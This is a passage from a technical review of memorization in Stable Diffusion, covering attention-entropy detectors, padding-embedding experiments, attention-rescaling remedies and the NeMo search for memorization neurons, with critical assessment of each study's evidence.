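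With a memorized prompt, the start embedding gets much less attention than with other prompts. The attention goes instead to particular words and to the end and padding embeddings, and stays there throughout the run. Ren and colleagues call the positions after the last word "summary tokens", since the text encoder lets them gather information from the whole prompt. They call any position that holds this persistent attention a "trigger token". However, heavy attention to a token does not prove that the copying depends on it, and the gradient score of Wen and colleagues may rank the same tokens differently.

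### Why concentrated attention can have high entropy

Ren and colleagues measure how widely the attention spreads by its entropy:

$$E_t=-\sum_{i=1}^{77}\bar a_i\,\log \bar a_i$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the share of attention that position $i$ receives at step $t$, averaged over all layers, attention heads (the parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer) and image positions. The entropy is zero when one position receives all the attention, and about 4.34 when all 77 positions receive equal shares.

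If memorized prompts concentrate attention on a few trigger embeddings, their attention entropy should be low. On v1.4, it is lower than that of normal prompts only at the start of sampling. The order later reverses, and by the last step memorized prompts have clearly higher entropy. This happens because the entropy sum includes the start embedding like any other position. The example below illustrates the effect with invented attention shares.

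| Prompt and step | Start embedding | One trigger token | All other positions, evenly | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, first step | 0.80 | none | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| Normal, last step | 0.95 | none | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Memorized, both steps | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

In this example, the memorized prompt has the same attention entropy at both steps, while the normal prompt's entropy starts higher and ends lower. At first the network spreads its attention over many words of the normal prompt, which raises the entropy. Later nearly all the attention settles on the start embedding, which lowers it. In real runs the entropy of memorized prompts also falls, but more slowly. The reversal disappears if one leaves out the start embedding and rescales the other attention shares to sum to one. The entropy is then 0.50 for the memorized prompt and 4.33 for the normal one at both steps.

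Later papers have often got the direction wrong. Kim and No write that memorized prompts have lower entropy. Huang and colleagues describe the entropy as "more stable", which fits its slower fall but not the difference in level that the detectors use. Even the first-step result does not hold for v2.0, where Ren and colleagues found higher entropy for memorized prompts at that step too.

The entropy is computed after averaging over image positions, so a high value can mean either that each position spreads its attention over many words or that different positions attend to different words. For example, if half the positions attend only to "dogs" and the other half only to "grass", each position has an entropy of zero, but the averaged shares have an entropy of 0.69.

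### Differences between types of copy and between layers

When a caption makes the model reproduce that caption's own training image exactly, the end and padding positions together receive more attention than the words. When a caption makes the model reproduce a template, or an image that belonged to another caption, the words receive more. Ren and colleagues attribute this difference to how similar the captions are to one another. Captions of the first type have little in common, so an embedding that summarizes the whole sentence identifies each one best. Groups of captions of the second type share a pattern, such as "Area Rug by Andover Mills" after a changing product name, so the network can learn to respond to the shared words and ignore the rest.

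In all these cases, attention to the end and padding positions falls more slowly during sampling than for normal prompts. Ren and colleagues suggest that normal images need different words in different regions, whereas one trigger can guide every region of a copy. They confirmed the slower fall on v2.0, but could not compare types of memorized prompts there because almost all of them are template cases.

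*You Don't Need All That Attention*, by Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, finds a less uniform pattern. In their exact copies on v1.4, the end token gets a large spike of attention, but several other tokens also have spikes, often higher ones. In template copies on v2.0, the end token gets less attention than in normal generations during the early steps and about the same later. This does not contradict the slower fall, because Ren and colleagues counted the padding positions together with the end token. But attention to the end token alone is a poor sign of template copying.

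The U-Net has 16 cross-attention layers, and in most of them the attention entropy at the first step overlaps considerably between memorized and normal prompts. The fourth and fifteenth layers separate the two best on v1.4, and the third and fourth on v2.0. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) also finds the strongest differences in early layers, which it numbers 0 and 3. Zhao and colleagues tracked the end token's share of attention through a whole run for one memorized prompt, a paraphrase that copied much less, and an unrelated prompt. In the downsampling half and the middle of the U-Net, the share stayed high for the memorized prompt but decayed quickly for the other two. In the upsampling half, which contains the fifteenth layer, it was low for all three. The fifteenth layer may therefore help identify memorized prompts by their entropy at the first step but not by the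 end token's share over a run.

### Two detectors and a second test

Ren and colleagues built two detectors from these patterns. One averages over the last $K$ sampling steps, a fifth of the total, so $K=10$ in a run of 50. With $t=0$ as the final step, the score is

$$D=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t<K}\Big(E_t+\big|E_t^{\text{sum}}-E_T^{\text{sum}}\big|\Big)$$

$E_t^{\text{sum}}$ includes only the end and padding positions, and $E_T^{\text{sum}}$ is its value at the first step. The first term is high for memorized prompts. The second is supposed to capture the slower fall in attention to these positions, but its sign looks wrong. A slower fall makes the difference from the first step smaller, so this term should lower the score of memorized prompts. If the formula is correct as printed, the score must distinguish memorized prompts mainly through the first term.

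The other detector is the cross-attention entropy of the fourth layer at the first step. It needs no later steps and no run with an empty prompt. The table compares both detectors with the text-conditional magnitude of Wen and colleagues, as measured by Ren and colleagues. Each accuracy cell gives the AUROC (the same as the AUC), then the TPR at 3% FPR, a looser threshold than the usual 1%. Every row uses one image per prompt.

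| Score | v1.4 | Seconds | v2.0 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0.9998 / 0.997 | 1.745 | 0.9783 / 0.881 | 4.220 |
| Fourth-layer entropy, first step | 0.9933 / 0.980 | 0.116 | 0.9968 / 0.977 | 0.281 |
| Text-conditional magnitude, first step | 0.9662 / 0.835 | 0.132 | 0.9215 / 0.580 | 0.315 |
| Text-conditional magnitude, 50 steps | 0.9957 / 0.988 | 2.582 | 0.9831 / 0.963 | 6.072 |

Based on these figures, the fourth-layer entropy is the best choice for a quick check. It is slightly faster and much more accurate than one step of the older metric, and on v2.0 it has a higher AUROC than the older metric at any setting.

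Jeon and colleagues got far worse results when they repeated the test with more varied normal prompts, drawn from COCO, Lexica, a set of captions for game monsters, and Ren and colleagues' GPT-4 prompts. With one image per prompt, the AUC of the fourth-layer entropy fell to 0.846 on v1.4 and 0.848 on v2.0, and that of $D$ fell to 0.606 and 0.809. At a 1% false positive rate, the layer entropy detected 11.6% of the memorized prompts on v1.4 and none on v2.0, and $D$ detected none on either model. Generating more images per prompt made little difference.

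Jeon and colleagues attribute the gap to the GPT-4 prompts, which resemble one another. That seems right, because the first-step text-conditional magnitude hardly changed between the two tests on v1.4 (0.966 and 0.976). Webster's prompts are mostly headlines, product names and other web captions. Entropy depends on the number of words in a prompt and the number of padding positions after them, so a detector that looks nearly perfect may be partly separating web captions from GPT-4's sentences. The original scores measure how well entropy separates those two sets, so they are not an estimate of its accuracy on ordinary users' prompts.

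### Removing tokens from the attention

Ren and colleagues removed tokens to test whether copying depends on the ones that receive the most attention, which attention patterns alone cannot show. They generated an image from each prompt, saved the starting noise, and then repeated the run with more and more positions masked. They masked the positions that received the least attention first and never masked the start embedding. To mask a position, they set its logit (its input to the softmax) to minus infinity, which makes its attention weight exactly zero.

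Removing positions soon changed the image from a normal prompt, but the image from a memorized prompt hardly changed even after 60% of the positions were gone. Beyond 90%, with about eight of the 76 positions left, the memorized image changed much faster than the normal one. So the least-attended positions contribute almost nothing to a copy. The test is weaker evidence that only a few tokens matter, since removing 60% still leaves about 30 positions.

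The same operation gives a remedy. Ren and colleagues mask all the end and padding positions and multiply the logit of the start embedding by a factor $C$:

$$(s_1,\;s_2,\dots,s_{77})\;\rightarrow\;(C s_1,\;s_2,\dots,s_{77-S},\;-\infty,\dots,-\infty)$$

$S$ is the number of end and padding positions, and $C$ is usually between 1.1 and 1.25. If the start logit is 4 and $C=1.25$, the start embedding's weight relative to the others grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. Without the masking, this would raise its share in the invented example above from 0.20 to 0.40 and lower the trigger's from 0.75 to 0.56.

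Rescaling reduces the attention on every token after the first by the same proportion, so it cannot single out a trigger among the words. Ren and colleagues note that the tokens with the most attention lose the most, but this is true only in absolute terms. Rescaling also works only if the start logit is positive, because multiplying a negative logit by 1.25 would make it more negative and reduce the start embedding's share of attention.

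On v1.4, the remedy lowered the mean similarity to the training images from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3. It adds no network runs. The embedding adjustment of Wen and colleagues had a similar effect but took about 20% longer. In example images, masking alone and rescaling alone each left some copies intact. With $C=2$, rescaling alone did prevent the copies, but it sometimes made the celebrities in the prompts unrecognizable.

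Ren and colleagues also used entropy during training. They fine-tuned a model on 200 image–caption pairs repeated 50 times each, plus 20,000 other images, and skipped any pair whose entropy exceeded a threshold for its noise level. Similarity fell to about 0.2, with little loss in how well images fit their prompts. The rule is puzzling at the highest noise levels, where memorized prompts on v1.4 have lower entropy than normal ones during sampling. If attention behaves similarly in training, the rule should discard normal pairs first at those levels.

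### Words, and the embeddings that follow them

Changing a word in a memorized prompt can stop the copying even if the word's own embedding matters little, because the change also alters the embeddings of the end token and all the padding tokens. Kim and No therefore studied the embeddings instead of the words.

CLIP's training pulls the end embedding of a caption towards the embedding of its image and pushes it away from those of other images. During training, the other positions matter only for what they contribute to the end embedding. Stable Diffusion, however, uses all 77 embeddings. In v1.4, the end token is repeated to fill the sequence, and the repeats have almost the same embedding as the original.

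The attention formula shows what repetition does. Positions with the same embedding get the same logit $s$ from any image position, so $n$ of them together count in the softmax as

$$n\,e^{s}=e^{\,s+\log n}$$

A prompt of 20 tokens, about the average for Webster's labelled cases, leaves 56 positions after the last word. If their embeddings were identical, they would act like a single end embedding with its logit raised by $\log 56$, or about 4.

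Kim and No tested the parts of the sequence separately by replacing embeddings after encoding, always leaving the start embedding in place. They used the 458 prompts that reliably produce exact copies, 86 from Webster's labelled set and 372 from MemBench. The table gives the mean SSCD similarity between the images generated with the altered and unaltered embeddings, so 1 would mean no change.

| Change to the embeddings | Similarity to the original output |
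|---|---|
| End embedding set to zero | 0.95 |
| Padding replaced with copies of the end embedding | 0.85 |
| Words and end replaced with the average padding embedding | 0.50 |
| Words and padding replaced with the end embedding | 0.49 |
| Words set to zero | 0.42 |
| Padding set to zero | 0.07 |
| End and padding set to zero, leaving only the words | 0.04 |

Setting the end embedding to zero has almost no effect, as expected if dozens of near-copies of it remain. Setting the padding to zero stops the copying, even though the words and the original end embedding remain. Kim and No also swapped embeddings between two prompts. Swapping the end embedding alone had no visible effect, but swapping it together with the padding produced an image that matched the other prompt.

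The word embeddings contribute less than the padding to an exact copy, but they evidently still contribute a good deal. Replacing the padding with the end embedding leaves a similarity of 0.85, and replacing the words as well leaves 0.49. Removing the words brings the average down to 0.42. Kim and No treat a similarity near 0.5 as a minimal change and conclude that the word embeddings have "surprisingly minimal influence". The results support a weaker claim, since others use 0.5 as the lowest score that counts as a likely copy.

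Setting an embedding to zero also differs from masking it. A zero embedding has a zero key and a zero value, so its logit is 0 rather than minus infinity. The position still receives weight in the softmax but adds nothing to the output. With 55 padding positions zeroed, a large part of the attention may go to them, which would weaken the influence of the whole prompt. The prompt still had an effect, however. The images without padding matched the text moderately well, with a CLIP score of 0.29, the same as those without words, and they no longer resembled the copy.

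Kim and No present their finding as a challenge to *Padding Tone* (2025), which found that models with a frozen text encoder put no useful information into the padding during encoding. *Padding Tone* replaced the padding embeddings with those from a prompt made only of padding. These are ordinary encoder outputs, so this method avoids the problem with zeros. On 500 new prompts, Stable Diffusion 2 produced almost the same range of images with and without the original padding. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, whose text representations change during generation, did use the padding. In FLUX, the padding alone gave images with a CLIP score of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for no prompt.

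The two results may not conflict, because *Padding Tone* did not test v1.4 or memorized prompts. Kim and No made the replacements in the table only for memorized prompts, so their results don't show whether padding matters more for those prompts than in ordinary generation on the same model.

Repetition of the end token also cannot explain why only some captions are memorized, because every short prompt on v1.4 has the same repeated token and almost none produce a copy. The padding may give the end embedding unusual influence over the picture, but something else, such as duplicates in the training data, has to link that embedding to one image.

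### Fixes that change the padding

Kim and No propose two remedies. The first pads the prompt with exclamation marks instead of end tokens before encoding, then sets the embedding of the one remaining end token to zero. The second keeps the usual padding and sets 70% of the padding embeddings to zero, starting next to the end token. The table gives the similarity to the unaltered output and the CLIP score.

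| Remedy | Similarity, 458 exact copies | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Exclamation marks as padding | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Exclamation marks, end embedding zero | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 70% of padding set to zero | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Attention masking and rescaling (Ren and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The first row is the most informative because its intervention keeps the prompt's words and sets nothing to zero. The exclamation marks come after the prompt, so their embeddings can still carry information from it and could in principle identify the caption. But the U-Net no longer receives dozens of near-copies of the end embedding, and most of the copying stops.

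The unfamiliar padding barely affected normal prompts. On 1,500 of them, the average CLIP score stayed at 0.35 with exclamation marks alone, and was 0.34 when Kim and No also removed the end embedding. Quality scores hardly changed either. The fix therefore needs no detector, and it takes no longer than ordinary generation.

The full padding fix works much less well on all 500 candidate prompts, where average similarity was 0.39, compared with 0.20 for Ren and colleagues' remedy. Their remedy reduced quality more, with a CLIP score of 0.26 compared with 0.29. Most of the 500 are looser cases, in which Ren and colleagues found that attention goes more to the words. Changing the padding leaves the word embeddings unchanged, while rescaling the start logit also reduces the attention they receive. The padding account therefore fits exact copies best, as expected, since Kim and No selected their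 458 prompts for exact copying.

### What else changed in Stable Diffusion v2

Kim and No see further support in v2.1, whose text encoder already pads with exclamation marks. In a plot of the embeddings for one prompt, the end and padding positions form a single cluster in v1.4 and separate clusters in v2.1. Exact copies are also very rare in v2.1. Kim and No call removing the repeated end token "the major driver" of that improvement, ahead of removing duplicates from the training data.

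The comparison cannot support this ranking, because the padding was only one of several changes. The developers of v2 also removed duplicate training images, the best-documented cause of copying. They trained on a different selection of images and replaced the text encoder with OpenCLIP, which has its own weights and training data. Any of these changes could have reduced exact copying. Kim and No argue that removing duplicates cannot eliminate memorization entirely, but even if they are right, we don't know how much of the fall in copying came from removing them.

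There is also evidence that neutral padding does not prevent copying. Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned v2.1 on small datasets with duplicated images, and it produced copies. The original v2 models also still reproduce many templates. A fair test would train the same network on the same data twice, once with each kind of padding, and count the copies. Without such a test, the evidence for the padding account comes from the experiments on v1.4, and v2.1 is only consistent with it.

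### Adjusting the attention for each prompt

Zhao and colleagues argue that no fixed rule about which positions to suppress can work for every prompt, since the spikes fall in different places. Their method finds the spikes during sampling. For each text position $i$, it takes the highest attention that any image position gives it, $M_i$, and compares this with the other text positions:

$$Z_i=\frac{M_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

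where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $M_i$. If $Z_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the method multiplies that position's logits by a factor $\alpha$ below 1. It repeats this at every step, and only in the middle of the U-Net and the half that reduces the grid. Applying it to all layers gave a worse balance between copying and quality.

A second component, called GUARD, also pushes sampling away from the original prediction. Write $\epsilon^-$ for the noise prediction with the prompt and normal attention, $\epsilon^+$ for the one with reduced attention, and $\epsilon_\emptyset$ for the one with an empty prompt. GUARD replaces classifier-free guidance with

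$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\emptyset+s\,(\epsilon^+-\epsilon_\emptyset)-r\,(\epsilon^--\epsilon_\emptyset)$$

Setting $r=0$ leaves the attention change alone. A larger $r$ subtracts more of the direction that leads to the copy.

To make the test harder, Zhao and colleagues kept only prompts whose normal outputs have an SSCD similarity to the training image above 0.7. This left 72 exact and 143 template cases on v1.4, and 96 template cases on v2.0. For every method, they chose the settings that gave the lowest similarity while keeping the CLIP score within 15% of a reference value.

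| Method | v1.4, exact | v1.4, template | v2.0, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.735 |
| Embedding adjustment (Wen and colleagues) | 0.115 | 0.545 | 0.260 |
| Noise adjustment (Han and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.479 | 0.401 |
| Masking and rescaling (Ren and colleagues) | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.356 |
| Reduced attention at spikes | 0.109 | 0.530 | 0.193 |
| Reduced attention with GUARD | 0.079 | 0.517 | 0.193 |

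For exact copies on v1.4, suppressing individual spikes is barely better than masking every end and padding position. Its advantage is larger on v2.0, where the end token is not unusually prominent in template copies. For template copies on v1.4, mean similarity stays at nearly 0.5 or more with every method, and Han and colleagues' noise adjustment works best.

Zhao and colleagues' method is fairly indiscriminate on exact copies, although they describe it as surgical. They give $\tau=3$ as an example of a threshold, which would single out extreme values, but when they used the attention change alone on exact copies, they searched only thresholds between 0.01 and 0.05. At those values, practically every position with above-average attention counts as a spike. Restricting the change to selected attention heads also made it much less effective on exact copies.

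GUARD did no measurable harm on 200 normal prompts. Zhao and colleagues also tried it on Stable Diffusion v3.0, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. Only 39 of Webster's 500 prompts gave a similarity above 0.3, so there was little copying to prevent. GUARD lowered the average similarity for those prompts from 0.337 to 0.168, and the CLIP score from 0.213 to 0.181.

### From correlation to cause

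These interventions show that copying depends on how the U-Net attends to the text. Which part of each change reduces copying is harder to determine, because reducing attention to a trigger usually weakens the influence of the whole prompt. On 340 of the candidate prompts, Joo and colleagues doubled the attention weights of the words and cut those of the padding to a tenth, leaving the start and end tokens unchanged. The mean similarity to the training images fell from 0.547 to 0.205. However, the changed weights no longer summed to one, so the total contribution of the text could also change. As a control, Joo and colleagues rescaled the weights to sum to one, and the similarity was 0.383. About half of the reduction therefore remains when the total attention is fixed and only its distribution changes.

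Most of these 340 prompts are template cases, for which Ren and colleagues found more attention on the words than on the end and padding positions. Doubling the weight of the words did not, on average, preserve the templates, which suggests that attention shares are not a good guide to what causes copying. Joo and colleagues also found that damping the end token along with the padding reduced similarity only a little further, from 0.208 to 0.190 in one setting on all 500 prompts, and lowered the images' scores on an automatic preference measure. This agrees with Kim and No's finding that the single end embedding has little effect while the padding remains.

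Attention entropy is less directly tied to the cause of copying. Joo and colleagues compared the entropy of the attention on the words with the length of the text-conditional noise prediction over the first ten steps. Among normal prompts, lower entropy, meaning more concentrated attention, went with a longer prediction (a correlation of −0.43). Among memorized prompts, the correlation was weakly positive (+0.20). The concentration of attention therefore doesn't consistently track how strongly the text steers the image. The content of the attended embeddings and how the network uses their values must also matter.

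Copying also doesn't require CLIP's repeated end token. DeepFloyd IF uses T5 instead of CLIP as its text encoder and works on pixels instead of latents, yet 56 of 144 images it generated were template matches. A version of Joo and colleagues' attention change, with settings chosen on Stable Diffusion, lowered that number to 29. The images also fitted their prompts less well, so some of the reduction may come from weaker conditioning.

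In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the padding experiments show how the prompt triggers many exact copies, but not where the model stores the images. The text encoder's weights stayed fixed during the diffusion model's training, so the encoder cannot have learned the copied images then. Its embeddings can specify which training image to copy, but the U-Net's weights have to turn them into the picture.

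## Single neurons whose removal stops the copying

If the U-Net's weights turn a memorized prompt into its picture, switching off the right weights should stop the copying. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) introduced a search for such weights, called NeMo, and ran it on Stable Diffusion v1.4, one prompt at a time. For many prompts that produced exact copies, switching off a few units stopped the copying, and for some, one unit was enough. The paper calls these units *memorization neurons*. Developers can delete them before releasing a model, which is an advantage over remedies that act during sampling, because anyone running the model can turn those off.

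A neuron in this sense is one output of a value layer, the part of cross-attention that turns each text embedding into a value vector. Neuron $i$ computes entry $i$ of that vector:

$$v_{ji}=w_i\cdot e_j$$

Here $e_j$ is the text embedding at position $j$, and $w_i$ is a row of 768 weights in the matrix $W_V$. Deactivating the neuron means setting its output to zero at all 77 positions, which is the same as setting $w_i$ to zero.

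### Which layers the search covers

Hintersdorf and colleagues left out the query neurons because queries come from the image features and contain information about the text only indirectly. Keys come from the text, but the softmax makes their effects interdependent, so zeroing one key neuron may hardly change the attention weights. Value neurons have no such interdependence, so zeroing one removes its contribution completely.

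To check this choice, Hintersdorf and colleagues generated ten images for each of 100 memorized prompts, zeroing one whole key or value layer at a time. Among the 16 value layers, the first and the seventh, which is in the middle of the U-Net, affected copying most. The nine in the upsampling half had almost no effect. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that attention to the end token stays high for a memorized prompt only in the downsampling half and the middle. The other five value layers in the downsampling half had little effect individually, but Hintersdorf and colleagues kept them in the search in case they matter in combination.

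Zeroing the keys of the fourth or sixth layer also reduced copying, but the images often looked worse or no longer matched the prompt. With all keys at zero, every attention logit is zero, so each image position attends equally to all 77 embeddings. The layer still passes on information from the prompt but no longer links particular words to particular places in the image, which may explain both problems.

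They also switched off a random half of the units in individual convolutional layers. The memorized images still appeared at lower quality, though in some cases generation collapsed entirely. Switching off many units in fully connected layers did not stop the copying either. This is evidence against a single indispensable unit in those layers, since a random half would often include it. But the image could still depend on many units if they are redundant enough that half of them can produce it.

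The search therefore covers seven value layers, which in Stable Diffusion v1.4 contain 5,760 neurons.

### Scoring a prompt after one step

The search has to test many combinations of neurons, so generating finished images each time would be slow. NeMo uses only the first denoising step. For a starting noise $x_T$, it computes the *noise difference*

$$\delta=\epsilon_\theta(x_T,e_p)-x_T$$

Substituting the formula for the clean prediction gives

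$$\delta=\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}}-1\Big)x_T-\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_T}{1-\bar\alpha_T}}\;\hat x_0$$

At Stable Diffusion's first step the two factors are about 0.0025 and 0.07, so for a memorized prompt the noise difference is essentially a faint negative of the clean prediction. That prediction already shows the training image, whatever the starting noise. NeMo rescales each noise difference to run from 0 to 1 and compares two of them, $a$ and $b$, by their structural similarity (SSIM):

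$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

The $\mu$ are means, the $\sigma^2$ are variances, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance, and the constants $C$ keep the division stable. Identical patterns score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The rescaling discards the overall size of the noise difference, so this score measures something different from Wen and colleagues' metric, which is a length. This score also needs no guidance, so it takes only one network run per starting noise.

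To set a threshold, Hintersdorf and colleagues computed the highest similarity between any two of ten starting noises for each of 50,000 ordinary LAION captions. The average was 0.358 and the standard deviation 0.07. They added the two and no longer count a prompt as memorized if its score is below 0.428. As a detector, the score has an AUC of 0.98 and detects 87.6% of the 500 candidate prompts at a 1% false positive rate.

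### Following one prompt through the search

Take "Living in the Light with Ann Graham Lotz", the portrait caption from the discussion of text-conditional magnitude. NeMo first averages the absolute output of each neuron over the 77 text positions. It then compares this activation $a_i$ with the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the same neuron on ordinary prompts:

$$z_i=\frac{a_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

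The search deactivates every neuron whose $z_i$ is more than 5 from zero and recomputes the similarity score. If the score is still above 0.428, it lowers the cutoff to 4.75 and also deactivates the neuron with the highest activation in each layer. Each further round, if needed, lowers the cutoff by another 0.25 and adds the next most active neuron in each layer. Ranking by activation catches neurons that vary so much on ordinary prompts that even a very high activation is not an outlier. After four reductions, the cutoff is 4 and the search has added up to 28 neurons through this ranking.

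In the overview diagram for the Lotz prompt, this stage produces three candidates, neurons #221, #124 and #362. The next stage, refinement, removes unnecessary candidates. It switches all the candidates in one layer back on while the others stay off, and drops them from the list if the score remains below the threshold. It then repeats the test with each remaining neuron. For this prompt, switching off #221 alone is enough to stop the copying. The images Hintersdorf and colleagues show with only that neuron off vary with the starting noise instead of repeating the portrait. Switching it off disables one row of 768 weights in the first value layer, out of about 860 million weights in the U-Net.

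The search takes about 14 seconds on average for an exact copy and 44 seconds for a template, and refinement takes up most of that time.

The pseudocode differs from this description in ways that affect the result. The main text describes the score as similarity between different starting noises, but the search in the pseudocode compares the noise differences when the candidates are off with those when every neuron is on. It therefore stops once the first step no longer resembles the original one, even if the new predictions still resemble one another. The search also stops when the cutoff for $z_i$ reaches a minimum, and refinement then only has to preserve the score reached so far. When this happens, the final list of neurons may not stop the copying.

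### How much copying stops

Hintersdorf and colleagues classified a candidate prompt as verbatim if at least one of ten images had an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to the paired training image, and as template otherwise. They then generated images from new starting noises, with a guidance scale of 7. The table gives median SSCD similarities. The last column compares each image with the one the unaltered model produces from the same noise.

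| Change | Verbatim: to training image | Verbatim: between outputs | Template: to unaltered output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Random neurons off | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Memorization neurons off | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Embedding adjustment (Wen and colleagues) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Attention rescaling (Ren and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Four random tokens added | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

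The random neurons came from the same layers and matched the memorization neurons in number, so the choice of neurons matters. The search ended with a median of 4 neurons for verbatim prompts and 21 for template prompts. It ended with a single neuron for 28 verbatim prompts, and with five or fewer for two-thirds of the verbatim prompts. Prompt fit hardly changed, with a CLIP score of 0.31 compared with 0.32 for the unaltered verbatim prompts.

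*Finding DoRI*, a later paper that shares several authors with the NeMo paper, reports less favourable results. Deactivating the neurons lowered similarity for the 112 verbatim images from 0.90 to 0.33, but for 20% of them the original prompt still produced at least one copy in ten attempts. On Stable Diffusion v2.0, with a filtered set of clearly memorized prompts, similarity fell from 0.77 to 0.23, and 6% of the images were still reproduced. NeMo therefore works on more than one model, but it does not stop every exact copy, even with the original captions.

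Copying of templates is harder to stop and harder to judge. About 30% of the template prompts needed five neurons or fewer turned off, but a third needed 50 or more. The search found 156 neurons for a navy blue rug, 242 for a set of terrier-print car seat covers and 379 for a "Mermaid Magic" phone case. For some template prompts, the copying continued even with all the neurons it found turned off. Hintersdorf and colleagues conclude that in these cases the memorization is distributed over many neurons in several layers. They suggest that this spread is related to the greater variety of template images.

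The similarity figures for templates are a poor measure of how much copying stopped. Even with every neuron on, the median similarity to the training image was only 0.04, so it could hardly fall. Hintersdorf and colleagues attribute this to templates reproducing only parts of an image. Their rule also counts every candidate below the 0.7 threshold as a template, including prompts that reproduce a different training image from the paired one. The similarity to the unaltered output falls from 1.00 to 0.05, but this shows only that the picture changed.

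The two papers also disagree about how varied the template images were before any neurons were turned off. Hintersdorf and colleagues report a similarity between outputs of 0.17 with all neurons on and 0.12 with the memorization neurons off, while *Finding DoRI* reports 0.90 and 0.55. The higher figures fit templates better, since a template's composition should stay the same across starting noises. They also suggest that turning off the neurons restores only part of the normal variety.

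### A sufficient set, not the only one

Refinement leaves a set in which every neuron seemed necessary when the search tested it, but other sets could work too. Suppose that switching off neurons A and B together stops a copy, and so does switching off C alone. All three are candidates. If the search tests A first, it switches A back on while B and C stay off. The copy still doesn't appear, so the search drops A. It then drops B for the same reason, leaving only C. If the search tests C first, it drops C and keeps A and B. The search can therefore find one memorization neuron or two for the same prompt, depending on the order of testing.

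The ablations in the NeMo paper show how much the count depends on such choices:

| Search setting | Median neurons, verbatim | Median neurons, template | Verbatim similarity to training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (score threshold 0.428) | 4 | 21 | 0.09 |
| Threshold 0.288 | 10.5 | 32 | 0.08 |
| Threshold 0.358 | 6 | 30 | 0.10 |
| Threshold 0.498 | 3 | 7 | 0.10 |
| Search with guidance on | 3 | 6 | 0.09 |
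| No refinement | 26.5 | 674.5 | 0.07 |
| No top-activation rule | 11 | 30 | 0.11 |

All these sets stop exact copying about equally well. The typical template prompt has 6, 21 or 674.5 memorization neurons depending on the settings, so the number does not depend on the image alone. The small sets still show how little of the text's path into the U-Net one has to block to stop the copying.

The search can also return a long list of neurons for a prompt that isn't memorized. Hintersdorf and colleagues ran it on 500 ordinary LAION prompts. It found no neurons for 442 of them, but a median of 62 for the other 58, about three times as many as for the template prompts. Some false alarms are unavoidable with a threshold only one standard deviation above the average. The search also misses some memorized prompts. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues,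 2025) repeated it on the 500 candidate prompts and found between 0 and 436 neurons per prompt.

*Finding DoRI* reports that the search finds no neurons for verbatim prompts in the second, sixth or seventh value layer. Yet zeroing the whole seventh layer was one of the two most effective interventions in the earlier test. Copying can evidently depend on a layer even when it doesn't depend on any single neuron there strongly enough for the search to keep that neuron.

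### The cost to ordinary images

To check for side effects, Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off up to 750 memorization neurons, starting with those the search had found most often, and generated images from COCO captions. They measured quality mainly by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they match better. FID and two related measures changed only slightly. Switching off random neurons gave similar results.

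Switching off more than 750 neurons may reduce image quality more. *Finding DoRI* switched off all the neurons its search had found for a whole group of prompts. The FID rose from 14.44 to 15.16 for the verbatim neurons and to 18.97 for the template neurons. A related measure, the Kernel Inception Distance, did not get worse in either case, so the size of the damage is uncertain, though for the verbatim neurons it seems small by either measure.

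Hintersdorf and colleagues also compared the outputs of the attention layers on 500 ordinary prompts. With up to 150 memorization neurons turned off, the average cosine similarity to the normal outputs stayed at 0.98 or above. They infer that other neurons can take over the function of those turned off. But a value neuron computes a fixed function of the text embeddings, so its output does not change when another neuron in the same layer is off. A simpler explanation is that the memorization neurons contribute little to most ordinary images.

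### What a shared neuron represents

Some neurons are involved in many copies. Neuron #25 in the first value layer and the podcast neuron #221 together account for 17% of the verbatim prompts. The prompts for #25 include "Prince Reunites With Warner Brothers, Plans New Album" and similar headlines about Aretha Franklin, Emma Watson and the footballer Freddy Adu. The prompts for #221 include "Passion. Podcast. Profit." and "The Health Mastery Café with Dr. Dave". In the third value layer, neurons #507 and #517 are involved in template copies of many phone cases.

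Deactivating neuron #25 alone stops the copying of at least 11 images. Its 768 weights cannot contain them, since the latent of one image has 16,384 values. The neuron's output cannot depend on the image being generated, because its only input is the text. It most likely detects something the captions have in common, such as the style of a celebrity headline, while the rest of the text signal determines which image appears.

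Hintersdorf and colleagues describe neuron #25 as associated with depicting people and neuron #221 with podcast covers. These labels come from reading the prompts and do not fit perfectly. For example, one of the seven prompts shown for #221 is "Mothers influence on her young hippo". The shared feature could be an aspect of the wording or image layout that "podcast" does not capture.

Another ablation suggests that some of these neurons also help generate ordinary images. Without the rule that adds the most active neurons in each layer, the search needed 11 neurons for a typical verbatim prompt instead of 4. The neurons this rule adds have activations that vary widely on ordinary prompts, so they are unlikely to be used only for memorized images. Switching off neuron #221 and generating new podcast covers would test this directly. The quality measurements used COCO captions, which describe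 everyday scenes, so they could easily miss damage to a category as narrow as podcast covers.

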